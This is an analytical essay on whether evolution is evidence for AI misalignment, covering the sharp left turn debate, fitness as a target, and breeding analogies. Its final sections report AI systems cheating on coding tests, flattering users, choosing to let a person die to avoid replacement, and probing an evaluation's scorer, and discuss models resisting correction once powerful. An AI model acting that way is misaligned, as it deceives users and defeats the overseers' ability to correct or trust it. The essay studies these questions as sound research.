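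Genes can still specify a lot about a brain's wiring by using rules that apply to many cells at once. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, point out that wiring is very similar from one fruit fly's brain to another's and is largely under genetic control. They add that genes can encode the coarse wiring between regions, but not the strength of each connection.

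A network with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, almost 190 times as much as the genome. A developer can copy all of it, including everything the network learned.

The bottleneck also limits what selection can draw from experience. Grimmer estimates that a single line of human descent has heard about 730 billion words over the past 100,000 years, at 20,000 words a day. He compares this with the 300 billion or so tokens on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, which is a similar amount. But at 25 years per generation, the line contains only 4,000 generations, each hearing about 180 million words before reproducing. Selection depended on how many children each ancestor had, whereas gradient descent uses an error for every token.

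### How learning can guide evolution

Organisms can't write what they learn into their genes, but learning can still affect which genes spread. This is the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Baldwin proposed in 1896. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024) explains that learning can make part of a useful set of genes valuable when that part would otherwise be worthless.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated the effect in organisms with 20 possible brain connections. Only one of the roughly one million (2²⁰) possible arrangements gives any advantage. Each connection has a gene with three forms: 1 makes the connection, 0 leaves it out, and ? provides a switch that the organism can set. The organism tries random switch settings until it finds the good arrangement or runs out of attempts.

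Without learning, an organism with 19 correct genes does no better than one with none, so selection does not favor partial progress. If each organism can make 1,000 attempts at setting its switches, one with ten correct genes and ten switches has a 62% chance of finding the good arrangement, and one with 11 correct genes and nine switches has an 86% chance. A single wrong gene reduces the chance to zero. Correct genes therefore spread, even though no organism passes its switch settings to its offspring.

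In the simulation, populations that learned found the good arrangement after producing far fewer than a million organisms, while populations that didn't learn never found it. Sexual reproduction made the search harder for those that didn't learn, because even an organism with all 20 correct genes would probably not pass the full combination on to its offspring. In the populations that learned, the last few switches tended to remain, because an organism with two switches needs only about four attempts and gains little from having the answer in its genes.

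Hinton and Nowlan call their example extreme and unrealistic. If real fitness landscapes already slope gently towards good designs, the Baldwin effect matters much less. Learning also helps only if the organism can recognise success, which requires some inborn standard.

Learning can also protect poor genes from selection. Shreesha (2023), in *Role of Morphogenetic Competency on Evolution*, evolved simulated embryos whose cells could rearrange themselves before selection acted. Evolution improved the cells' ability to rearrange themselves instead of perfecting the genes for the starting arrangement. The genes came to determine more of the final arrangement only when rearrangement carried a penalty.

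### An experiment with evolved networks

Midler and Vazquez tested the Baldwin effect in neural networks. In each generation, they trained every network briefly with gradient descent and scored it afterwards. The best networks became parents, but their offspring inherited the weights from before that training, with small random changes. Selection therefore favoured starting weights from which a network could learn well.

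One task was to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at the task before training than they had been at the start of evolution, but they needed 148 passes through the data to master it, compared with 1,597 for a network without the evolutionary stage. The method did worse on a second task, balancing a pole on a moving platform. Evolved networks kept the pole up for about five time steps, no longer than untrained ones, although they responded more consistently.

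Evolving this faster learning took a great deal of computation. With 100 networks per generation, as in the plain genetic algorithm, the evolutionary stage would take 40 million passes through the data. Each network trained from the result needs 1,449 fewer passes, so the total saving would match the computation spent on evolution after about 27,600 networks. Genes have built far more brains than that, but AI developers rarely train so many large models from one starting point.

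eLife published the study as a preprint with reviews and judged the work useful but the evidence incomplete. One reviewer wanted a comparison with networks that alternate between brief training and random noise, to show how much selection contributes. The same reviewer found it implausible that a genome could carry a full set of weights, a problem known as the genomic bottleneck. The other reviewer pointed out that earlier researchers had developed very similar algorithms, and suspected that the results depended heavily on the amount of training per generation.

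Mutation alone might explain part of the speed-up. The starting weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations, the noise would add up to a standard deviation of about 0.63, roughly 11 times the original spread. Networks like these often learn slowly from very small weights, so larger ones could help even if selection hadn't favored them. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen parents would test this. Until that is done, the study is weaker evidence for the Baldwin effect than its tenfold speed-up suggests.

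### The sharp left turn

In both simulations, each new generation had to learn everything again. Humans avoid some of this by teaching. Alignment researchers disagree about whether the rapid rise in human abilities that followed is a warning about AI.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in areas far beyond their training, while the alignment they seemed to have fails to carry over. He calls this the *sharp left turn*. His main precedent is human evolution, since people reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He doesn't think the turn requires AI systems to improve their own design, because humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

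Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the precedent. His argument has six steps:

1. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what they learn disappears when they die, so only genes carry information to the next generation.
2. Learning within a lifetime is much faster than genetic evolution.
3. Human culture allows some of what one generation learns to reach the next.
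4. Human abilities rose suddenly because culture let this fast learning accumulate.
5. AI developers don't run billions of steps of inner learning, delete the learner, and then take one outer step.
6. The human case is therefore no evidence that AI systems will make a similar leap.

In this account, culture is training data that one generation produces for the next. A person who works out how to make a fishing net can show a child, who then learns in a day what may have taken the inventor years. Pope compares this to distillation, in which a model learns from another model's output. In the earlier paired equations, culture is part of the environment E, and what the population P has learned changes E.

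### Testing the arithmetic

Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. That gives about 1.2 billion updates per generation, compared with one for genetic evolution. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters lasting culture, culture still changes about 100,000 times faster than genomes.

He chose one part in 10,000 for illustration, and the result doesn't depend much on it. With one part in a million, culture would still be about 1,200 times faster, and the two would be equally fast only at about one part in 1.2 billion.

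The units are a bigger problem. The calculation assumes that a brain update adds at least as much useful information as a generation of selection, but no one has measured either. It also counts a generation as one step, although selection sorts many individuals at once. Counting each genome in a population of 10,000 as a separate test would reduce Pope's ratio to about 12. Counting all 10,000 brains as well would restore the ratio, but much of what those people learn is the same. The calculation makes it plausible that culture is much faster, but the exact figure means little.

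Speed also doesn't guarantee accumulation, because people forget skills and die before teaching them. Suppose each generation loses 10% of its culture's knowledge and adds knowledge in proportion to what it already has. If it adds 9%, only 0.004% of the original amount remains after 1,000 generations. If it adds 11%, knowledge grows about 21,000-fold over the same period. A small improvement in teaching or memory can therefore turn a long decline into sustained growth.

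This supports Pope's claim that gradual changes in the brain could have a sudden effect. But it also suggests that a small change in how well knowledge survives can start a leap, which makes leaps harder to rule out elsewhere.

The first premise is also too strong. Young songbirds learn songs from adults, and chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching others. Beavers pass on ponds, which affect both what young beavers learn and which genes spread. None of these species has had a rise in abilities like that of humans, so being able to pass something on isn't enough to cause one. Humans may also have needed language, control of fire or larger groups, and Pope doesn't show how much each contributed.

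### Different training runs

Pope also disputes the common comparison between modern humans and a model that behaves differently after deployment. The comparison treats the ancestral environment as the training distribution and modern life as the distribution shift. He argues that a person born today has a new brain that learns from modern data, rather than one trained on the savannah and then deployed in a city. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore, in his view, different "training runs" of a similar system.

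Experience trains the brain. A child in Tokyo and a child in an Ice Age camp would differ even if they had identical genes, because they would learn from different experiences. An adult who moves to a new country is more like a deployed model, but still keeps learning.

Modern life is a new training run for the brain, but if the genome is the thing being trained, it is a distribution shift. The genes behind the taste for sugar, for example, now build brains in places where sugar is no longer scarce.

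An AI developer may use nearly the same training methods for several models but train each on a newer collection of web text, including text that earlier models wrote. The methods resemble a genome, and each model resembles a brain that grows up in a different culture. Under Pope's distinction, human history is therefore a poor guide to what a single model does after deployment, but a better guide to how successive models might differ.

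### What Pope's critics dispute

Pope argues that to repeat the human leap for the same reasons, a developer would have to deliberately create an inner learner whose training objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He considers this dangerous and absurdly inefficient. In one meta-learning method, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

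Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that these conditions are too strict. An inner learner could cause trouble even if nobody created it deliberately, and it would only need to outperform the outer process at the tasks that matter. Supervision may not help if it is too slow. His example is monastic communities, which have few children and so stayed small while culture changed slowly. Culture now changes faster, which lets ways of life that produce few children spread before selection can limit them.

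Pope replies that his list covers only leaps with the same cause as the human one. That answers the complaint about strictness, but it narrows his conclusion, since an AI system could make a leap for a different reason.

Pope accepts that AI could also advance rapidly by contributing to AI research and by seeking out or refining its own training data. Mowshowitz thinks these are close to what humans did when they learned to teach one another and to produce material for their children. Pope sees little similarity in the first case and moderate similarity in the second. He expects smaller jumps from both, because neither would suddenly make use of a huge amount of previously wasted learning.

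Developers train most large models from scratch, which looks like the waste in human evolution. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times as much computation as the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the newest one, so even perfect reuse of their training would add little.

Mowshowitz also rejects the claim that evolution provides no evidence at all. If civilisation had developed smoothly over millions of years, he argues, people would find a sharp left turn less likely, so the leap that did happen should make it somewhat more likely. Suppose someone initially gives a 20% chance that powerful learners generally tend to leap, and thinks such a tendency would certainly have produced the human leap. The effect of the human case then depends on how likely the leap was without any such tendency:

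| Chance of a human leap without a general tendency | Belief in the tendency after seeing the leap |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 83% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

Pope puts the chance close to 100%, because he thinks culture made the leap almost inevitable. The songbirds and chimpanzees are a reason to doubt that, but also to doubt any general tendency to leap. Mowshowitz is right that the human case is some evidence, but it is weak because so much depends on the chance in the first column, which nobody knows.

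His answer to the "training runs" claim is more persuasive. If each generation's values depend on its training data and conditions, then each new model's values do too, and developers will keep changing the data and conditions. So even if each human generation was a fresh training run, that gives no assurance about how the next model will turn out.

### How AI systems learn after training

One commenter on Pope's post suggested that long chains of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, nearly meet his three conditions. The suggestion is worth taking seriously because of the amount of text involved. If a model writes 50,000 tokens per attempt and learns from 1,000 attempts at a time, it produces 50 million tokens for each update of its parameters. That is about a twenty-fifth of Pope's figure for brain updates in a human generation.

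But a token changes only the text that the model reads next, not its parameters. Another commenter added that training can use the contents of the reasoning, whereas selection can't use what an animal saw or thought. The model also starts with some representation of human values, which it keeps after each attempt. These are substantial differences, though the same commenter thinks it's a bad idea to train on the reasoning. A developer who rewards only the final answers gives up part of training's advantage over natural selection.

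An AI agent's saved memory is a closer match to culture. The language models in use in 2026 generally keep their parameters fixed while they work, but an agent can save notes, instructions and programs for later sessions, so this material can grow between model updates. Similarly, human culture grew enormously over history while genes changed little.

The Core War experiment is a small example. The language model never changed, but its archive of programs improved, with an outside simulator determining which programs to keep. An agent that maintains its own notes also needs some way to judge them, or errors will accumulate along with discoveries. Pope similarly argued that models that learn on their own have to be better at recognising good output than at producing it.

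The evidence so far supports Pope's view of the size of the gains. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before it saves its first note, whereas a newborn brain has learned almost nothing of its culture. Absolute Zero and SPADE refined their own training tasks, which is Pope's second route to rapid progress, and improved their average scores by about 10 and 8 points. METR estimates that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is far less than a factor of 100,000.

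His critics have the better case on structure. In 2023, Mowshowitz cited a comment that language models couldn't learn autonomously the way humans and AlphaZero do. Models can now write their own training tasks, and agents can carry what they find from one session to the next. If agents gain and lose useful notes the way cultures gain and lose knowledge, growth could become much faster once agents keep more than they lose, even though past gains were modest.

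People can read an agent's notes, delete them or retrain the model, which natural selection never did to a culture. How much protection this gives depends on how often they do it. Thousands of agents sharing notes that nobody reads would be much closer to Pope's unsupervised inner learner than an agent whose notes people check every day. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the wider dispute, likewise traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomously AI will work and how closely people will supervise it, though its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

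## What a changing environment does to the alignment argument from evolution

The dispute over the sharp left turn is mainly about how quickly AI systems might gain abilities. Alignment researchers also use evolution to argue about what a capable system would want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who understood natural selection would still have found it hard to predict that humans would enjoy ice cream or that peacocks would grow enormous tails. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is similarly hard to predict what a model trained by gradient descent will do once it has more power. The argument has five steps:

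1. Natural selection shaped humans by one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans don't aim at that criterion. They want things that used to go along with it, such as sex and sweet food.
3. The gap between what humans do and what would maximise their fitness widened when they acquired new technology.
4. Gradient descent also shapes a model by a criterion, and it may likewise produce a model that aims at something else.
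5. A powerful AI system may therefore pursue aims that nobody chose, and this may become visible only in situations that its training didn't include.

The book goes beyond "may" and claims that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*).

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares, writing as So8res, hoped nobody would dispute that people regularly give up some fitness for other things they value. He expected more argument over the stronger claim that if an AI system's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

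### Whether selection had one target

Kaj Sotala, in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, denies that selection optimised humans for fitness. In his view, selection favours whatever traits help under current conditions, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

One of his examples is the peppered moth. Light moths were the norm in England because birds had trouble seeing them. Soot from factories then darkened some cities, and dark moths became more common there. When the pollution fell, light moths became the norm again. Selection favoured light wings, then dark wings, then light wings again, though a biologist could say that it favoured fitter moths throughout.

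Sotala also imagines breeding 100 moths for light wings. A single gene has a light variant, which makes up 60% of the copies, and a dark variant, which makes up the other 40%. He lets all 36 moths with two light copies breed, along with 75% of the 48 moths that have one of each and half of the 16 moths with two dark copies. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, the light variant goes from 120 copies to 5,400, for a fitness of 45, and the dark variant goes from 80 to 2,600, for a fitness of 32.5. These fitness figures only reflect how much he favoured light wings. If he had preferred dark moths, the dark variant would have had the higher fitness.

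The usual definitions support him. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 5 Summary* defines natural selection as any consistent difference in fitness among different types, so selection favours the fitter types by definition. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each one fitness measures the intensity of selection. On this account, biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

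However, a loss function is a measure too, and it still makes sense to say that gradient descent lowers the loss. The commenter leogao, replying to Sotala, points out that a breeder first chooses a colour and then arranges for moths of that colour to reproduce, whereas in the wild the surroundings determine which colour is favoured. If the surroundings turned black, the breeder would go on favouring light moths, but wild birds would start eating them. The rule "whichever moths survive and reproduce better" describes selection in England before, during and after the pollution, while "light moths" describes it only before and after.

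Leogao also thinks machine learning has the same combination of changing tactics and a constant rule. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a tactic may beat weak Go networks early in training and then stop earning rewards because all the opponents have learned to defend against it, even though the rule for winning stays the same.

Researchers can even use fitness as the reward rule. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, give each learning agent a genotype and model its reward on inclusive fitness, which accounts for the genes the agent shares with others. The best behaviour can then depend on which other agents are present, while the reward formula stays the same.

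Sotala answers that a Go program always earns its reward by winning, whereas selection favours bacteria that make a toxin at some times and bacteria that don't at others. He compares the bacteria to a Go program that earns rewards for winning until it wins consistently, and then for losing. But this comparison confuses a tactic with the rule for giving rewards. Making a toxin corresponds to a move in Go, and a good move can also become a bad one when opponents change. At every stage of the toxin cycle, selection favours the bacteria that outgrow their rivals.

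Sotala makes a better point about what the two processes can teach. In Go, the winner always has more territory, and the program can detect this from the board. Leogao suspects that AlphaGo has a collection of specialised habits and no general aim of winning. Sotala expects the same, but adds that training would push all those habits towards victory. A fox, by contrast, can't observe how many great-grandchildren it will have, so selection could work only through things the fox does notice, such as hunger and danger.

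What selection has favoured can also be described in more than one way. In a cold climate, selection favours thick fur. It equally favours growing thick fur in the cold and thin fur in the heat, because the two traits differ only once the climate warms. In principle, it would also favour an animal that grew thick fur because it had worked out that this would maximise its fitness. Which of these animals evolves depends on what mutations can produce and on the resources each design needs. The third design is impossible for a dragonfly, for example, because its brain is too small to contain the idea of fitness.

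Fitness can be interpreted in more than one way. In a comment on Soares's post, TurnTrout asks whether fitness has to involve genomes or could include the same information written in binary. Past selection doesn't determine the answer, because until recently no organism could store its genes on a computer. The premise that selection had one criterion is therefore true only in a limited sense. Selection favoured whatever left more descendants in each environment, but this was never a single trait or desire that selection could have built into a brain.

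### Whether people aim at fitness

*Thou Art Godshatter* describes agents that would care only about inclusive genetic fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce, eat because they had reasoned that reproduction requires food, and give up sweets as soon as sweets became harmful to survival. People aren't like this, but a critic could reply that humans pursue fitness imperfectly, as they pursue most things.

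Another commenter on Sotala's post offers a harder case. A man who donates to a sperm bank can have dozens or even hundreds of children whom other people will raise. Most men could find this out in seconds, yet very few donate. The commenter says that men who don't donate are giving up more than 10,000% in extra fitness that they could gain at "next to no cost".

Some sperm donors have very large numbers of children. *Ethical sperm donation* quotes an article saying that the average donor at Cryos, a Danish sperm bank, can assume he has fathered 25 children. It also describes a donor who learned that he had 70 children and appears to have had more than 200 by 2013.

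But the figure of 10,000% is too high for most men. A man who would otherwise have two children would need about 200 more to reach it. According to BioEdge (2025), Germany limits a clinic donor to 15 children and the United Kingdom to ten families. The United States has no legal limit, but professional guidelines recommend at most 25 children per donor in a population of 800,000. Even so, 15 extra children would give the man 17 instead of two, more than eight times as many.

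The gain also depends on how many men donate. Suppose donated sperm leads to 5,000 births a year in some country. If 200 men share those births, each averages 25 children a year, but if 500,000 men share them, each averages a hundredth of a child. Most men therefore couldn't have hundreds of children this way. But a man deciding today competes only with the present number of donors, so the opportunity is still open to him. Very few men take it, which is good evidence that people don't aim at fitness.

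Sotala replies that sperm banks did not exist in the environment where humans evolved, so selection never favoured donating to them. In his view, this explains the behaviour without supposing a misaligned inner optimiser. He is probably right, but his explanation also concedes the premise, because a man who can work out exactly what a sperm bank would do for his fitness still follows desires that evolved before sperm banks existed.

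### Whether new surroundings widened the gap

Contraception is the usual example of the gap between human desires and fitness. In an earlier list of reasons for pessimism about AI, which Sotala quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that humans stayed in line with reproductive fitness up through the invention of farming, then acquired much more technology, including contraception, very quickly compared with the pace of natural selection.

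Sotala finds this misleading because people limited their families long before modern contraception. He cites a book on the anthropology of childhood, which reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 recorded births ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry small children from place to place and feed them well into their teens. Farmers can put children to work much earlier, and they have larger families.

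In Sotala's account, selection gave people several desires, including for sex, for having children and for looking after them, and a way of weighing these against other desires according to circumstances. The same weighing led foragers to have few children and farmers to have many. Sotala cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is now returning people to forager-like ways. He also cites a 2022 study in which 22% of those polled neither had nor wanted children, which means that most people still have or want them.

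The commenter who raised sperm banks objects that infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of energy. Leogao agrees that people still have the desires they evolved with, but replies that those desires now have different consequences. Suppose, for example, that each of a forager's n children has a 1 − n/10 chance of surviving to adulthood, because the parents can feed and carry only so many, while in a rich country 99% of children survive regardless of family size.

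| Births | Survivors in a forager family | Survivors in a rich country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.95 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 7.92 |

A forager who stops at five children leaves more survivors than one who has eight. In the rich country, a couple who stop at two have only a quarter as many surviving children as a couple who have eight. The extra attention their children get could make up for this, but only if it led each of them to have four times as many children as each child from the larger family. So the gap can have widened even if Sotala is right that people weigh their desires as they always have.

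The gap is between the number of descendants people have and the number they could have. Technology has greatly increased the number of copies of human genes. There were a few million people when everyone lived by foraging, and there are more than eight billion now. Population size alone gives no sign of a problem so far.

People made these new surroundings themselves, faster than selection could respond. Suppose 1% of people carry a gene variant that leads them to have 10% more children than everyone else. The variant would take about 48 generations to reach half the population, or 1,200 years at 25 years per generation. The contraceptive pill has been on sale since 1960, which is less than three generations. In that time, the variant would have gone from 1% to about 1.3%.

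The sperm-bank commenter likewise expects that if present conditions lasted for enough millennia, men would gradually evolve a strong desire to donate. But conditions are unlikely to last that long because people keep inventing things.

### Three readings of the self-generated environment

The fact that selection's products change their own surroundings might weaken the argument from evolution, strengthen it or make no difference.

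On one reading, a changing environment weakens the argument, because evolution had no constant target for humans to miss. Sotala describes selection as favouring one trait and then another more or less at random, and contrasts this with training an AI system to classify pictures, where the developer always wants the same thing. Humans still care about particular things that selection favoured, such as their children's survival. A model trained towards one goal throughout might therefore keep that goal more reliably than humans have kept theirs.

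The contrast is less sharp than Sotala suggests. Factory soot was a random change for the moths, but the toxin cycle in bacteria is not random, because each type creates the conditions that favour the next. Developers also train models on several criteria at once. A chatbot may earn rewards for both accuracy and pleasing its users, and a flattering answer can earn the second reward at the expense of the first. Even if a single criterion never changes, a learner may not aim at it. Leogao says the argument doesn't depend on whether the criterion or the environment stays the same.

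In reply, Sotala accepts a weak version of the argument, that behaviour may drift some unknown distance from a goal when circumstances change. He rejects the strong version, that humans have completely abandoned what selection favoured and so AI behaviour will probably diverge beyond recognition. Most people still want children and take care of them, which supports his view. Changing selection pressures also weaken the strong version, because "what selection favoured" then includes many particular desires that people still have.

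On the reading that strengthens the argument, capable products bring about their own distribution shift. In the earlier arms race between two species, each generation closed 4% of the distance to an optimum that kept moving away. In general, if the optimum moves by v per round and the outer process closes a fraction k of the gap, the gap settles at:

gap = v / k

In the arms race, v was 0.08 and k was 0.04, so the gap was 2. If v had been 0.8, the gap would have been 20. Human culture greatly increased v but changed k little. A deployed model that nobody retrains has a k of zero, so the gap grows for as long as its surroundings keep moving in the same direction. AI systems could also increase v by doing research and writing software.

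Developers can retrain a model within months, so their k is much larger than natural selection's. Barnett and colleagues are optimistic for this reason. They point out that models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI deployed them, observed problems and fixed these in later versions. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that such corrections are possible only while an AI system is too weak to resist them, so the methods have to work on the first try after that. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the boundary is sharp. They say that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't easily take over the world, and that AI systems will probably pass through a similar stage. This is plausible, but it also means that k could start to fall before anyone has lost control completely.

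The formula describes organisms with fixed desires. An organism that aimed at fitness itself could work out the best thing to do in its new surroundings, so it would have no gap. Self-made changes to the environment therefore don't make training more likely to instil the wrong aim, but they make the consequences worse if it does.

Leogao argues that the changing environment does not affect the argument, which depends only on whether learners acquire abstract drives. He gives the example of eradicating a disease, which nobody could do for most of history. Eradicating smallpox required large-scale manufacturing and international organisations, but the motives were curiosity, altruism and fear of death, which people had always had. If an old drive can suddenly lead to completely new behaviour, a bad drive might also go unnoticed until circumstances change.

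Sotala finds the same example reassuring. Ancient people wouldn't have understood vaccines, but they would have understood why someone wanted to end a disease. He argues that people would generally be happy with the result if an AI system's values stayed that recognisable. But ancient people would recognise modern aims because they had the same drives. A developer is in a position more like that of natural selection, applying the criterion from outside. Unused sperm banks are a failure by the criterion of fitness, even if the desires of donors and non-donors would seem familiar to their ancestors.

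I would read the self-generated environment as leaving the step from criterion to aim largely unchanged while making the later steps more serious.

A changing environment can also help if it changes during training. If a goal and its stand-in always occur together, a learner can't tell them apart. New situations may separate them, and further training can then correct a learner that has settled on the stand-in. Contraception became available after selection had shaped human desires, and selection has had almost no time to correct them since.

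### Whether training is more like breeding

Some critics of the argument from evolution compare training to selective breeding. A breeder decides which animals reproduce and usually where they live, and developers similarly choose the text a model reads, the tasks it attempts and the behaviour that earns a reward. The critics' favourite example is the dog, because people favoured animals that behaved well around them over thousands of years, and most dogs now do. On this view, it makes little sense to fault dogs for failing to maximise their fitness in every possible environment, because nobody bred them for that.

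Breeding is still a form of selection. Boudry and Friederich separate typical cases of natural selection from marginal ones using Darwinian spaces, a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Its dimensions include how faithfully traits are copied and how smoothly fitness changes with each genetic change. For the alignment argument, it also matters who sets the selection criterion and who supplies the situations. Dog breeders do both, whereas no one does either in the wild.

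Gradient descent has two advantages over breeding. It adjusts every parameter directly, whereas a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation. Language models also learn human concepts. A language model can describe in detail what people want from a companion, an idea that no wolf gene contains, so developers can try to connect the model's behaviour to a concept it already has. But the same model can describe cruelty just as well, so understanding a concept doesn't guarantee acting on it.

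The example of dogs is only moderately reassuring. Breeders select for what they can observe, and they have only seen how dogs behave with a dog's intelligence and power. A vastly more intelligent dog might want a world full of affectionate owners without caring whether they were the people who exist now. Breeding can also have unwanted side effects, such as the breathing problems of flat-faced dogs.

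The comparison becomes weaker when models generate their own tasks, as they did in Absolute Zero and SPADE. The developers were like a breeder who judges sheepdogs at trials but lets the dogs lay out the course. They still set the criterion for a good task and could inspect the results, but they no longer chose most of the situations that shaped the model.

The unguided conjecturer in Bailey and colleagues' experiment illustrates the risk. It earned its reward with statements of little use for the real targets. People had chosen the criterion, but the model's own learning led to data they wouldn't have chosen. The comparison with breeding therefore holds for the overall criterion, but for the data only as far as people check them.

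Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, conclude that "you do get what you train for". They prefer to compare gradient descent with learning in the brain rather than with evolution. They argue that selection's results are hard to predict because it works on two levels, genomes and brains, whereas gradient descent and learning in the brain each work on only one. For example, they say, someone who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will predictably come to agree.

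The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but not to reject it. The two levels do differ, which weakens any direct inference from genes to trained networks. But the lending example relies on long experience with human children. A child whom adults punish for lending might learn that lending is wrong, or might only learn not to get caught. The adults would see the same behaviour in both cases until the child had a chance to lend in secret.

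The second level can also return when one model writes the tasks that train another, or the code that runs the training, because developers are then shaping a process that shapes the final network. They can inspect much of that process, which natural selection cannot do, but the result is harder to predict than when they choose the data themselves.

### What trained models have learned

Experiments on trained models bear more directly on the step from criterion to aim than any comparison with animals does. One commenter on Sotala's post starts from the equation for REINFORCE, a simple method of reinforcement learning:

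θ(t+1) = θ(t) + α G ∇ ln π(a | s, θ(t))

Here π is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, α is the learning rate, and G is the total reward that followed the action. Doubling G doubles the size of the step. The equation doesn't require the policy to represent G or aim at it.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an early experiment that shows what can happen as a result. As the commenter describes it, the researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same rewards. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the upper right.

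The commenter sees the mouse's behaviour as highly consistent, since it went on doing what training had reinforced. That is a fair description, and it suggests that developers could predict behaviour by studying which actions training rewarded. But the researchers judged the mouse by whether it reached the cheese, and it didn't. To predict this, they would have needed to notice that the cheese was always in the same place during training. That is easy with a maze, but a large language model's training may contain many such coincidences that nobody has noticed.

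The situations in the training data can matter more than the reward. The same commenter cites *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which studied agents that learn from a fixed record of behaviour. On many standard datasets, these agents learned to perform well and safely even when the researchers set every reward to zero or reversed its sign. Agents that collect their own data are much more sensitive to the reward. If the data affect learning this strongly, then in a self-generated environment an agent's early habits also influence its later ones, by changing the data it learns from.

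Researchers also disagree about how to interpret evidence from deployed language models. Yudkowsky and Soares list several cases in an online appendix to their book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update, and several models chose to let a person die in an invented scenario where this would save them from being replaced. Yudkowsky and Soares think one would expect such cases if models have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that flattery, cheating and self-preservation are very human, and that such behaviour is rare.

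Neither side separates the gap between what developers want and what they reward from the gap between what they reward and what the model comes to aim at. A model that is rewarded for passing tests and rigs them has met the criterion exactly, and so has a model that is rewarded for high user ratings and gets them through flattery. These cases show that developers can choose a poor criterion. The evolutionary comparison doesn't address that problem, because nobody chose fitness. The cases are evidence about what the model aims at only if the behaviour continues where it earns no reward.

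Some behaviour does spread in this way. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Developers can reduce the effect through inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions ask for the bad behaviour so that the model doesn't learn to produce it unasked. The same rewarded actions can therefore lead to different habits in different training contexts. This supports the claim that the criterion alone doesn't determine the aim, but it also means that developers have a form of control with no counterpart in natural selection.

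METR reported in August 2026 that agents that attacked an outside company during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. An aim connected to scores would explain this, but so would an ordinary attempt to complete the task, because knowing how a test is scored could help an agent with almost any goal in it.

Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be just as suspicious of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, since they might be planning to poison everyone. They add that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations absent from the training data, and rarely catch one plotting against them.

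This experience is evidence against aims that would show in ordinary use, but much weaker evidence against aims that would matter only if a system had far more power. An observer of ancient foragers would have seen that their desires usually led them to raise surviving children, but could not have learned from this what their descendants would do with a contraceptive pill. By moving the cheese, the researchers found out what the mouse was pursuing. A comparable test for a language model has to separate the reward from what its developers want, in a setting where the model can't do harm and doesn't behave differently because it recognises the test.
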